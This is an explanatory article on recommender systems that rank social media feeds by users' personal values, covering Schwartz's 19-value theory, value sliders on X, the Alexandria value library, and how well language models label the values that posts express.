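# Ranking by personal values: how recommenders represent what users value, and the costs to privacy, variety and fairness

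## Recommenders, human values and the parts of a value-aware system

A recommender system is software that selects items from a large collection and ranks them for a particular user. Recommenders choose the posts in a social media feed, the next video, the songs in an automatic playlist and the products on an online shop's front page. Most rely heavily on predictions of what the user will do, such as click, like, reply or keep watching. Ordering items by these predictions is called engagement-based ranking. Some newer systems also use a representation of what the user values, such as caring for others, keeping up a tradition or getting ahead. Value-aware ranking uses such a representation to help order items.

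### From a huge pool to a short list

Most large recommenders work in stages, because running the best model on every item for every visit would take too much computation. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis by academics and by practitioners from firms such as Meta, Google and Spotify, describes a simplified version that many commercial systems share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, rough stage narrows potentially billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model then scores each candidate. Many systems finish with re-ranking, which reorders the selected items, for instance to avoid showing five posts on one topic in a row.

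*TGR* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese internet company Tencent, describes this staged design as the industry's blueprint for a decade and presents models that now replace parts of it. One model scores candidates with a single large transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. Another generates a whole list as one object, without a separate step to score each item. Tencent places each new model behind its existing safety and business filters, and the staged design is still a fair guide to where a value score can enter. Outsiders can most easily add one at the re-ranking stage, since a browser extension can fetch the feed that a platform has assembled and reorder it. However, a re-ranker can only promote items that earlier stages let through.

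### How a recommender predicts what someone will do

Collaborative filtering recommends items that people with similar tastes have chosen. It doesn't need information about the items' content. For example, if people who liked the same ten films as Ana also liked an eleventh, the system recommends it to her.

A common way to do this at scale is to learn an embedding, a short list of numbers, for every user and every item. Training adjusts the numbers so that multiplying a user's list by an item's list, position by position, and adding the results gives a high total for items the user chose and a low one for items they passed over. Suppose Ana's embedding is (0.9, 0.1), one film's is (0.8, 0.2) and another's is (0.1, 0.9). The first film scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 and the second 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the recommender ranks the first film higher. Nobody names the dimensions. One may track something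 like "slow and sad", while another may not match anything a person could put into words.

A platform usually predicts several actions and has to combine the predictions into one score. *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, 2023) lists some of the outcomes that Twitter's published code predicted for each post: the user replies, the author responds to the reply, the user visits the author's profile, the user shares the post, or the user marks it as uninteresting. Many platforms then take a weighted sum, and choosing to weight replies above likes means deciding that conversation matters more than approval. If a reply counts 10 and a like counts 1, a post with a 2% chance of a reply and a 10% chance of a like scores 0.3, while a post with no chance of a reply and a 25% chance of a like scores 0.25 and ranks lower.

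Bernstein and colleagues argue that engagement-based feeds already embed values, mainly personal agency, enjoyment and stimulation. They also argue that engagement can misrepresent what users value. Americans value positive emotions over negative ones and mostly post positive things, yet they are more likely to share posts full of anger, disgust or fear, perhaps because such posts violate their values and so catch their attention. If so, users sometimes share a post because it conflicts with their values.

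### Measuring a ranked list

Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, measures how close the relevant items are to the top of a list. A relevant item adds 1 to the list's total in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third, following the formula 1/log₂(position + 1). Dividing the total by that of the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1. For example, if two of three items are relevant and the irrelevant one is in the middle, the total is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 out of a possible 1.63, an NDCG of 0.92. With the irrelevant item on top, the score falls to 0.69. The score also depends on what counts as relevant. In most offline tests, that means items the user clicked or rated highly, so a value-aware ranking that deliberately departs from clicks will score lower whether or not it serves the user better.

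Kendall's tau measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree. It is the number of pairs that both lists put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The orders A, B, C, D and B, A, C, D agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

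The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, can also measure how concentrated recommendations are on a few items. It is 0 when every item is recommended equally often and approaches 1 when a single item in a large catalogue gets all the recommendations. If a service makes ten recommendations from four films, and the films get 1, 1, 2 and 6 of them, the index is 0.4. A low Gini index does not guarantee variety for any one person. If a service showed half its users only westerns and the other half only musicals, the index would still be 0 as long as every film was recommended equally often.

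### What counts as a value

Ordinary recommenders model interests and preferences. An interest is a topic that holds someone's attention, and a preference is a leaning towards one option over another. An attitude is a judgement about a particular thing, such as a new road or a politician. Values are broader than all three. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory is used in most of the work on value-aware feeds, treats them as desirable goals that hold across situations and serve as standards for judging actions and people. In his theory, each person ranks values by importance, and the ranking differs from person to person. Schwartz (2022) adds that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them mainly when two values conflict in a choice.

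The distinction between interests and values matters in practice because different values can produce the same interest and the same behaviour. Someone who watches every birdwatching video may care about protecting nature, or may enjoy recording more sightings than anyone else in their club. A system that infers values from viewing has to guess which of these motives explains it.

In their 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues use "values" more broadly, to mean "what a person or group of people consider important in life", and their list includes privacy, accountability and diversity of content. Several of these are qualities people want in a service or a society. Schwartz's list describes what motivates individuals, so it is easier to turn into a profile of a single user.

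### Schwartz's circle of values

Schwartz's original theory of 1992 had ten basic values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the same range into 19. In both versions the values form a circle and shade into one another, so the number of values is partly a matter of convenience. Neighbouring values are compatible, so one action can serve both pleasure and novelty. Values on opposite sides of the circle, such as novelty and security, conflict, and a single action can seldom serve both.

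The 19 values fall into four broad groups, which sit at opposite ends of two axes. The everyday names below come from *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2026), by Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, who needed labels that social media users would understand.

| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | independent thoughts, independent actions, novelty, pleasure | Conservation |
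| Conservation | personal security, societal security, tradition, lawfulness, respect, humility | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power, wealth, reputation | Self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | caring, responsibility, equality, connection to nature, tolerance | Self-enhancement |

Pleasure, reputation and humility sit on the borders between groups, and their placement in the table is a convention.

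A person can hold two values that are opposite each other on the circle. Schwartz notes that people pursue competing values through different acts at different times. A feed can accommodate both values because it contains many items. For example, a user can want posts about mountaineering and posts about home insurance. The two conflict when they compete for the top place.

Psychologists measure the 19 values with the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read 57 one-sentence descriptions of people, three for each value, and rate how similar each person is to themselves on a six-point scale. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* gives the example "It is important to her to care for nature". The word "values" never appears in the questionnaire, which makes it suitable for people who have never put their values into words. People tend to think it socially desirable to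 call values important, so most answers fall at the similar end of the scale. To distinguish these answers more finely, the scale has four grades of similarity and only two of dissimilarity.

The questionnaire works fairly well across cultures. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) tested it in 32 language versions on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. Across all the groups combined, the 19 values fell around the circle in exactly the predicted order. The questionnaire measured 15 values reliably in the vast majority of groups and two more in most groups, but the remaining two less reliably. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, found the same 19 values and four broader groups of values among 9,590 people in China.

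Two cautions apply when recommenders use these scores. First, the values have much the same meaning across cultures, so researchers can compare how they relate to other things. But Schwartz and Cieciuch warn that comparing average scores between cultures can mislead without a stricter kind of equivalence, which studies this large rarely establish. People in two countries with the same score for tradition may not value it equally. Second, the questionnaire measures how important a value is in someone's life, while a recommender has to estimate how much content related to that value the person wants to see. Someone who values personal security highly may not want to see burglary reports every day.

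### The other meaning of "value-aware"

A search for "value-aware recommendation" mostly returns papers about money. *A systematic review of value-aware recommender systems* (De Biasio, Montagna and colleagues, 2023) defines such systems as ones that aim directly at economic value, for example through higher sales, profits or customer lifetime value. It dates the first studies to 2007, the term to a 2016 article by Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, and wider academic attention to a 2017 workshop. A typical example is *Value-aware Recommendation based on Reinforced Profit Maximization in E-commerce Systems* (2019), which argues that earlier methods fail to maximise the expected profit of a recommendation list.

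"Value" here never means profit, which a separate literature covers. The terminology is not settled. Bauer, Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Where are the Values?*, apply "value-aware" to news recommenders that serve journalistic and other human values, but note that researchers who study such values seldom use the term. Their review of 183 papers also found that many propose an algorithm to serve some value but test only how accurately it predicts what readers will choose.

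### How human values entered recommender design

Platforms were adjusting their recommenders for reasons other than engagement well before anyone had a general method. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) studied a series of such cases and found the same sequence in them. Designers notice and name a problem, such as clickbait, train a classifier on examples that people have labeled, and then use it to show less of that material.

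This works, but Stray and colleagues thought it too slow and too narrow. Fixing each problem takes months or years, and the fix often comes after the harm has spread. The problems that get attention are those that designers and their social circles happen to see. They called for better measures of whether a recommender serves people's values, a role for users in design, systems that learn values through interaction, and more weight on what people endorse after reflection. The larger 2022 synthesis extended this programme to measurement, comparing what designers can learn from behaviour, surveys and paid human raters.

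Social scientists have spent decades writing precise definitions of concepts such as support for political violence. In 2023, Bernstein and colleagues proposed a shortcut that uses a large language model to apply these definitions to posts. Designers pick an established measure, turn it into instructions for the model, check the model's ratings against those of human annotators, and add the result to the ranking formula. Their example used an eight-part scale of antidemocratic attitudes. In experiments with American partisans, feeds that took the scale into account lowered hostility towards the other party relative to engagement-based feeds.

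That proposal concerned values for society as a whole, which raised the question of who should choose them. Ranking by each user's own values lets the user choose, but this is an incomplete answer because what one person reads and shares also affects other people. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues took this personal approach using Schwartz's 19 values, and in one experiment people set sliders for their own feeds. The average Kendall's tau between the resulting feeds and the engagement-based originals was 0.06, meaning the two orders agreed on roughly 53 of every 100 pairs of posts, compared with about 50 for a random order.

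### What a designer has to decide

Every system of this kind stores a value profile, a representation of one user's values, and the form of that profile is the most visible design choice. Value weights are readable numbers, one per named value, such as tradition +0.75 and wealth −0.5. They are used with value labels, which score how strongly each item expresses each value. A learned user vector is a list of numbers that the system fits to a user's choices. As in any embedding, the dimensions have no names, so the user cannot read the vector and would struggle to correct it. A written profile is ordinary language, such as "more about local history and religious festivals, less about celebrities' houses", which a language model reads when it scores items. It can express conditions and exceptions that 19 numbers cannot, but their effect depends on how the model interprets them.

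The designer also has to decide where the contents come from. Stated values are reported by the user through a questionnaire, a slider or an instruction. Inferred values are estimated from clicks, ratings, writing or other behaviour. Behavioural data is far more plentiful than survey answers, but it is only a proxy for what people care about. Survey respondents, however, tend to give answers that make them look good. Some platforms combine the two sources by surveying a small share of users and training a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. The source of the values is partly independent of their form. A system can infer readable weights from someone's posts, or have a language model draft a written profile from a viewing history, but a learned vector is nearly always inferred.

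Where the profile is kept affects who can read, sell or leak it, and what the holder must do under privacy law. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that a central platform could run their method, as could a single community on a decentralised network such as Mastodon, or an individual user on a service such as Bluesky that lets people pick their own feed algorithm. A company that keeps the profile on its own servers can easily use it for ranking, but can also use it for other purposes. A profile on the user's own phone is harder for others to get at, but the phone must then either do the scoring itself or send some data out.

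## Named value weights and the weighted-sum ranking

Value weights are the easiest kind of value profile to read, and anyone can check the resulting ranking by hand. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built and tested a system that uses them for the "For You" feed of X (formerly Twitter).

### From labels and weights to an order

OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model, scores each post, including its images and links, from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values. A 1 means the post reflects the value slightly, and a 6 means it does so strongly. A 0 means the value is absent or the post contradicts it. The quality of the ranking depends on the accuracy of these scores. The user sets a weight between −1 and 1 for each value. A positive weight moves posts that reflect the value up the ranking, a negative weight moves them down, and the default of 0 leaves the value out of the calculation.

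The system multiplies each label by the matching weight and adds the 19 products. If a post's labels are v₁ to v₁₉ and the user's weights are w₁ to w₁₉, then

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

This is the dot product of the two lists. Collaborative filtering uses the same operation to compare a user's embedding with an item's, but here each position in the lists corresponds to a named value. The system sorts posts from highest to lowest score, and posts with equal scores keep the order the platform gave them.

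Suppose user A sets caring to 1 and achievement to −0.5, while user B sets achievement to 1. Both leave the other values at 0. Three posts are available:

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal for help with a sick friend | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Founder's post about record sales | 0 | 5 | −2.5 | 5 |
| Nurse's post about an award for patient care | 3 | 4 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 4 |

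A sees the appeal, then the award, then the sales figures, and B sees them in reverse order. A cake recipe would score 0 for both users, however much pleasure it expresses, because neither set a weight for pleasure. It would appear between the award and the sales figures in A's feed. In B's feed it would tie with the appeal, and X's original order would decide which came first.

Only the proportions between weights affect the ranking, so a user who sets only caring, at 0.25, gets the same feed as one who sets it to 1. If tradition has a weight of 1 and personal security has a weight of 0.25, a post about security needs a label four times as high to rank equally with a post about tradition.

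Posts that express several values at once also score higher. The researchers scored two example posts by hand to guide the language model. One of them, about people shot while carrying white flags, gets 6 for caring, 5 for equality and 3 for tolerance. For a user who sets all three weights to 1, it scores 14, while a post that expresses only caring cannot score above 6. Neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle share motives, so a user who raises the weights for a whole group of them may count much the same quality several times. The example also shows that users who ask for more caring can get distressing news.

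A label of 0 can mean that a post doesn't express a value or that it contradicts that value, so a post sneering at charity gets the same label for caring as a cake recipe. A user who cares about charity can push the sneering post down only by lowering the weight on some other value it expresses.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected 212,663 posts in their second experiment. Of these, 94.4% expressed at least one value, but for any particular value most posts scored 0. If a user changes only one slider, most posts are therefore tied and stay in X's order. If the user lowers that slider, posts expressing the value sink to the bottom, and the top of the feed may look much the same.

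The researchers also considered a strict order of priority, in which a lower value matters only when items tie on every higher one. They chose the weighted sum because Schwartz argues that trade-offs among all of a person's values represent that person better than the top few values alone.

### Whether people recognise the result

The first experiment tested feeds ranked by one value. In March 2025, 141 American X users installed a browser extension that collected posts from their For You feeds, and filled in the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each person then compared four pairs of feeds. One feed in each pair showed the top 20 posts in X's order. The other showed the top 20 after the system re-ranked the same pool of roughly 270 posts by one of the person's most strongly held values. The feeds had neutral names and appeared in random positions. Participants said which feed in each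 pair contained more content reflecting the named value.

Participants picked the re-ranked feed in 76.1% of 564 trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Fifty-two people picked it in all four of their trials, while about nine would have done so by guessing. If participants chose correctly whenever they saw the difference and guessed otherwise, they saw it in about half of the trials.

Participants recognised some values much more easily than others. They identified feeds ranked by caring or equality about 89% of the time, but the rate was 62% for independent actions and 47% for respect. Results for independent actions, respect, novelty and wealth were not reliably better than chance, although only eight people judged a feed ranked by wealth. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that some values are hard to grasp from a short definition, and that X's feed already favours content expressing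 openness-to-change values, so ranking by those values alters it less. A shortage of relevant posts may also have contributed. The researchers skipped a value only if no post in the pool expressed it, so some re-ranked feeds may have contained a few relevant posts followed by those X had ranked highest.

In a second experiment, in July 2025, 250 users adjusted their feeds themselves. Everyone saw 19 sliders, which moved in steps of 0.25, but could change at most one, two, three, four, five or all of them, depending on their group. The feed reordered as they moved the sliders. Afterwards they compared four pairs of feeds made from other batches of posts and tried to identify which feed in each pair followed their settings.

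People chose correctly in 63.4% of trials overall, in 72.6% if they had changed one slider, and in 61.5% if they had changed more. On the coin-toss assumption, people who had changed several sliders truly recognised their own feed less than a quarter of the time, a modest result for a system whose main attraction is that users can see what it does.

It is less clear how recognition falls as sliders are added. The main analysis tested for a steady decline with each extra slider and found no significant effect (p = 0.14). An exploratory comparison between one slider and several was significant (p = 0.02). Adding sliders beyond the first seems to have made little difference, since people who could change all 19 still chose correctly in 61.0% of trials. They didn't report significantly more effort than the others, although some said they had too many options, while people with a limit complained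 about the limit.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues think X's order may already reflect users' values to a small extent, which would partly explain why people had difficulty telling it apart from a value-ranked feed. In a follow-up with 69 participants, they replaced X's order with a random shuffle of the same posts. People with all 19 sliders then chose correctly 69.4% of the time, while the figure for people with one slider hardly changed, at 71.1%.

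### What people asked for, and what X had been showing them

The more detailed findings come from the 47 participants who could change every slider, and their 188 re-ranked feeds. Their slider settings matched their questionnaire answers only loosely. The correlation was positive for 93.6% of them and averaged 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. At that average, the questionnaire accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the settings. Sliders set automatically from a questionnaire would therefore often differ from what users would have chosen.

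Thirteen other people, recruited through university mailing lists, explained their choices aloud as they made them. One raised the achievement slider to get more posts about AI, and also got posts from a motivational speaker they liked. Another cared about protecting nature but lowered that slider because they expected people on X to amplify the worst of any discussion about it. Both set the sliders according to what they expected to see on X.

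The average Kendall's tau of 0.06 between users' feeds and X's order also comes from the group of 47. Individual feeds ranged from −0.57 (mostly reversed) to 0.67 (fairly close to X's order). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking does not reflect the values users want to see. The average supports this for the order of posts within the pool, but it does not measure how X chose the pool.

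To find out which values X's own feeds expressed most, the researchers added up the labels for each value, giving less weight to posts further down the feed, as NDCG does. Pleasure scored highest, with 8.86 out of a possible 42.4, followed by novelty with 7.13. Values focused on the self averaged 4.14, and values focused on other people averaged 1.55. Re-ranking by users' weights raised the totals for all 19 values because it moved posts that express values strongly up the feed. Self-transcendence values gained the most, 4.47 on average, while self-enhancement values gained 1.27.

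Another study by many of the same researchers seems to contradict this picture. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied 715 American X users in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), and wrote in an article for the news site Stuff that the posts the algorithm amplifies most are about tradition, obedience to rules and public safety. But posts about tradition can be scarce in the For You feed and still be amplified, if they are more common there than in the feed of accounts the user has chosen to follow. The team examined both feeds, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

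### A library of 78 values

In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2026) kept the weighted sum but offered users a much longer list of values. They began with 145 values from six published sources. Three are classics of social science: Milton Rokeach's value survey, Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Geert Hofstede's dimensions of national culture. The others are Stray and colleagues' 2022 list of values for recommenders, a study of what Reddit communities value, and a study of the Chinese platform Weibo.

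Two researchers then removed values that a language model could not sensibly look for in a post. They cut "control over your recommender" because it describes a platform, "diversity of content" because no single post can have it, and "personal preferences" because it depends too much on the reader. That left 111. The team labelled posts from the feeds of 100 X users and, where two values had a correlation of at least 0.6, kept only the one listed first. This left 78 values, and fewer than 3% of the posts expressed none of them. The merging is quick and repeatable, but it makes the library depend partly on the order of the list and on which values tend to appear together on X.

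Users reach the library through a browser extension, also called Alexandria. It first shows them five varied values, such as "appreciation" and "a world at peace", to move up, move down or ignore. It then suggests others with similar meanings, and users can browse the full list at any time. A slider sets the strength of each choice from 0.1 to 1 in either direction. The extension scrolls through the For You feed in the background, collects about 70 posts and sends them to the researchers' server, where GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, scores each post 0, 1 or 2 on each value the user has chosen. The weighted sum of these scores determines the new order. The process takes five to ten seconds.

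In the first study, 12 people tried the extension during interviews of 30 to 45 minutes. Each started with one of the six source lists and then used the full library, which ten preferred. They liked having more specific options, and several became more aware of the values in their feeds. Since everyone used the full library second, practice may explain some of the preference.

The second study randomly assigned 257 people to the full library (44 people) or to a single source list, and gave them ten minutes to adjust their feeds. People with the library set weights for 48.9% of its values on average, or about 38 each. The average weight differed reliably from zero for only 23 of the 78 values, so people showed no clear common leaning on most of them. On average, they raised "cheerful" and lowered "spam, reposts, bots". Even the least popular value, "committing", was used by 31.8% of people.

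Eighteen values had significantly different average weights in the two conditions, and 17 had lower weights among people who had the full library. The average weight for equality, for example, fell from 0.50 to 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues think people replaced it with more precise terms such as "broadminded" or "tolerance". That is plausible, but people may also have given each value less attention because they had 78 values and ten minutes.

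When asked what was missing, 84 people with a single list named a value they had wanted but not found. The full library contained a counterpart for 55 of these values (65.5%). Values missing from the library included wealth accumulation and those tied to particular identities, such as "queerness".

### Nineteen values or 78

Alexandria's experiment does not settle which approach is better, because Schwartz's 19 values were not among the six lists it tested. The library's gaps show that a longer list is not necessarily more complete. Some participants found wealth missing from the library of 78 values, although it is one of Schwartz's 19. Schwartz's theory is meant to cover the whole range of human motivation, while a library assembled from other lists lacks whatever they all left out.

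Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also argue for Schwartz's system because it describes how values conflict, whereas Alexandria treats them as separate items. Schwartz's theory does describe these conflicts, but their ranking formula doesn't use them. The sum treats the 19 labels as unrelated, and a user can raise both novelty and personal security without any warning that the two conflict. Participants' own settings only weakly followed Schwartz's circle of values. For now, the structure is more useful for interpreting people's choices in research than for helping users choose.

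The library's main advantage is precision. "Adding humour" and "accuracy" are closer to how people talk about their feeds than "independent actions", and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had to reword several of Schwartz's terms before showing them to users. The drawback is that the library makes it less clear what counts as a value. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that, without a clearer boundary, such a library could become a set of topic filters.

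A long list may also make it harder for users to tell whether the system is following their weights. Kolluri and colleagues did not test recognition with people, as was done for the 19 sliders. Instead, they asked three language models to identify the value-ranked feed from each participant's weights. They report that the models succeeded 71.3% of the time, ranging from 61% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 77% for a Gemini model. This suggests that the feeds follow the weights, though a person who has just set 38 of them may not be able to see it.

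Designers could also build a list from what users ask for. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes a study in which young American adults designed news feeds for imaginary people with given values, and the researchers collected the value dimensions that kept coming up. Such a list would probably use more familiar words than Schwartz's, but it would lack the decades of cross-cultural testing that his has had.

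### Where the weighted sum falls short

A weighted sum cannot express a condition, such as requiring two values together. Suppose someone wants posts that combine caring with achievement, like the nurse's award, but has little interest in either alone. Three posts have caring and achievement labels of (6, 0), (0, 6) and (3, 3). With weights a and b, their scores are 6a, 6b and 3a + 3b. The third score is always the average of the other two, so no choice of weights can put the mixed post above both others. Scoring each post by the lower of its two labels would give 0, 0 and 3, which puts the mixed post first. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention rules of this kind, and "and" or "or" controls, as possible extensions, but warn that more complex formulas are harder to interpret and govern.

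Like any re-ranker, both systems are also limited to posts that X has already filtered by predicted engagement. A platform could apply value weights earlier, when it selects candidates from all available posts, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues expect this to have a stronger effect. They also expect that a commercial platform would add value scores to its engagement score rather than replace it. Predicted engagement would then be one more label in the formula, with its own weight. The platform would presumably choose that weight, and if it were large enough, the user's 19 sliders would have little effect on the ranking.

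More open networks give outsiders more freedom. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes MySky, a Bluesky feed from Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta that lets anyone with an account see how it ranks posts and change the ranking. A live service like this could show which settings people keep after the novelty wears off, which the existing experiments cannot show because participants used the sliders in a single session.

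The participants were also all American, and in the second slider experiment 52.2% were Democrats and 12.4% were Republicans. People's values vary with their politics, so the large gain for self-transcendence may partly reflect who took part. More conservative participants might have asked for more tradition and security.

The biggest gap in the evidence is whether people benefit from a value-ranked feed. A user could correctly identify the feed that follows their settings and still find it dull or upsetting. Alexandria's interviewees mostly liked the control they had, but neither project measured whether people felt better, learned more or kept using such a feed. Epstein told Stanford HAI that value-based re-ranking is not a cure-all and might only echo people's tastes. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues raise the option of limiting how far each user can shape a feed.

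Testing whether a ranking method benefits people takes a much larger and longer experiment. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) followed 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 US presidential election. A browser extension either changed their feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit, using one of five ranking methods intended to improve public life, or left them alone. On average, the five methods narrowed the gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. They had no detectable effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Researchers, not users, chose the methods, so the results may not carry over to personal value weights, but they show that ranking a feed by appealing values doesn't necessarily make its users happier.

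## Labelling the values that content expresses

Both systems described so far label values with a general-purpose language model, which follows written instructions and has no special training for the task. In tests, such models estimate the average reader's judgement about as well as a single human rater does. But people often disagree about which values a post expresses, so few readers may agree with a label that matches the average judgement.

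### From a post to a list of numbers

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues send GPT-4o one prompt per post. The prompt starts with the names and definitions of all 19 values. Personal security, for example, is "safety in one's immediate environment". The prompt then explains the scale, shows the two posts that the researchers scored by hand, and ends with the new post. GPT-4o returns its scores in a fixed format that the ranking software can read. The researchers put all the values in one prompt, instead of building 19 separate classifiers, because Schwartz argues that some values have shared motives and others have conflicting ones.

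Small choices in this process affect the labels. If a post is a reply, the system averages the labels of every post in the conversation, so a cruel reply to a kind post can still be labelled as expressing caring. The prompt leaves out who wrote the post, although that can change how readers interpret it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also used a setting that lets the model's output vary, so the same post might get slightly different labels if it were labelled again. Kolluri and colleagues set this variation to its minimum for Alexandria, and told their smaller model to answer 0 if it was unclear whether a post expressed a value.

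An older method is to count words. *Towards Estimating Personal Values in Song Lyrics* (2024) describes how researchers compile and validate a dictionary, a set of words for each thing they want to measure. A program then counts how often a text uses the words for each value. Counting takes little computing power and is consistent, and anyone can see why a text got its score, but it ignores context. If the words for caring include "help" and "family", then "I'd do anything to help my family" and "my family is beyond help" get the same score. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) reports that dictionaries for moral values remain common in applied research but have poor precision compared with language models, meaning that a larger share of the texts they flag are false alarms.

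### Agreement with the average reader

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested GPT-4o's labels against human ratings from *Whose Values?* (2026), by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues. The test used about 4,500 posts, each of which at least four people had rated from 0 to 6. GPT-4o's labels differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on average, while a single person's rating differed from the average of the other people's ratings by 1.07. GPT-4o did worse than a single person on only three values: novelty, achievement and personal security.

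Kolluri and colleagues tested only 12 of Alexandria's 78 values, with 30 posts per value and five raters per post. The model's labels matched the average rater's on whether a value was present in 81.2% of cases, ranging from 68.8% for "restraint" to 100% for "biological and physiological needs". On the library's scale from 0 to 2, the model's mean error was 0.45, compared with 0.61 for a single person. The sample contained equal numbers of posts that the model had labelled 0, 1 and 2, so its accuracy could be quite different in an ordinary feed, where most values are absent from most posts.

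In *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025), graduate students accepted 83.5% of a model's Schwartz labels for 60 moral dilemmas, but they saw each label first and only had to say yes or no. This test is easier to pass than some others, because people may accept a label that they would not have chosen themselves.

Mean error can also make a labeller look more accurate than it is, because most human ratings are low. In the *Whose Values?* data, the average rating for power was below 0.5, so a program that gave every post a 0 would have had an error below 0.5, compared with GPT-4o's 0.60. Such a program would be useless for ranking, so a better test is whether people give higher ratings to the posts that a model flags. Epstein and colleagues report this comparison for an earlier prompt, which had definitions but no example posts. When GPT-4o scored a post 4 or more for connection to nature, people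 gave it 3.08 on average, compared with 0.47 for other posts. For power, the averages were 0.47 and 0.37, and for humility there was no reliable difference. A slider for nature can therefore rely on good labels, and participants in the first experiment by Jahanbakhsh and colleagues identified feeds ranked by that value every time. A slider for power may have little effect that users would recognise as related to power.

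GPT-4o may have looked worse than it is because its instructions differed from those for the human raters. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues told it to count only support for a value, while people filling in the rating form in *Whose Values?* reported which groups of values a post supported or opposed. GPT-4o could therefore give a post mocking charity a 0 for caring while a person who understood the post the same way gave it a 5.

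### How one label can fit the average and miss most people

For *Whose Values?*, 281 American X users, recruited to resemble the US population, let a browser extension collect posts from their feeds. The researchers chose about 5,200 of these posts, including extra examples of rarer values. Then 1,079 other recruits each completed a short training and a comprehension test, and rated 30 posts. This produced 32,370 sets of ratings, with a median of six per post.

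Agreement between raters was low even after the training. Epstein and colleagues ranked the 19 values by how strongly each person saw them in a post, and compared the rankings of people who had rated the same post. The average correlation was 0.201, and GPT-4o's correlation with individual people was lower, at 0.165.

Epstein and colleagues warn against taking these figures as absolute measures of quality. Most ratings are 0, so small differences can change a ranking a lot. If two people each see a different single value in a post, the correlation between their ratings is about −0.05, even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent. If neither sees any values, they agree perfectly, but the correlation can't be calculated and the researchers have to leave the pair out. The comparisons between people and models are more informative than the figures themselves.

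The disagreements are often reasonable. One post described an American football player thanking his fourth-grade teacher. One rater saw gratitude towards people who help us, which suggests caring and responsibility, while another saw a story about the player's success. By contrast, *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) found that people rating the partisanship of news segments agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The model's agreement with people was 0.87. The two studies use different measures, but their results suggest that labels are much more dependable when raters share an understanding of what they are rating.

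A model can have a lower error than human raters while matching none of them. Suppose six people rate the football post for caring. Three give it 0 and three give it 6, so the average is 3. A model that answers 3 has no error against the average, although it is 3 points away from every individual rating. Each person's rating is 3.6 points away from the average of the other five, so the model scores better than all six people.

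*From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) explains this advantage in statistical terms. One person's rating is a noisy estimate of what a group thinks, because it includes that person's own quirks. A model's ratings can be more consistent, and if they are not too biased, they will be closer to the group's average, even though the model has none of the group's experience. This makes models well suited to research on how a population perceives posts. A personal feed, however, has to satisfy one reader. Models newer than GPT-4o will not solve this problem, because readers would still disagree with one another even if a model estimated their average perfectly.

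### Adjusting labels to the reader

Epstein and colleagues address this by predicting which values each person would see in a post. They first improved the shared labels by fine-tuning GPT-4o on the average ratings of 600 posts. These were the posts on which people agreed most, out of 1,000 with more than six ratings each.

They then looked for a few questions that would reveal how one reader differs from another. In a preliminary study, 51 people all rated the same 30 posts on all 19 values, which gave 570 post-value pairs. The researchers subtracted each pair's average rating to leave only the disagreements, then used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in a table of numbers. Twenty-five patterns accounted for 86% of the variation. For each pattern, they picked the pair that expressed it most strongly and turned that pair into a question. One question was how far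 a post about getting out the nice plates for the holidays reflects novelty, and another was how far the same post reflects pleasure.

A new user answers these 25 questions once. For each value, a random forest (which averages the predictions of 500 decision trees) then predicts the rating this user would give a post from their answers and the shared model's 19 labels for that post. The table shows how well each source of labels matched individual people's ratings.

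| Source of the labels | Average correlation with one person's ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| Average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on high-agreement posts | 0.294 |
| Trained GPT-4o plus the user's 25 answers | 0.334 |

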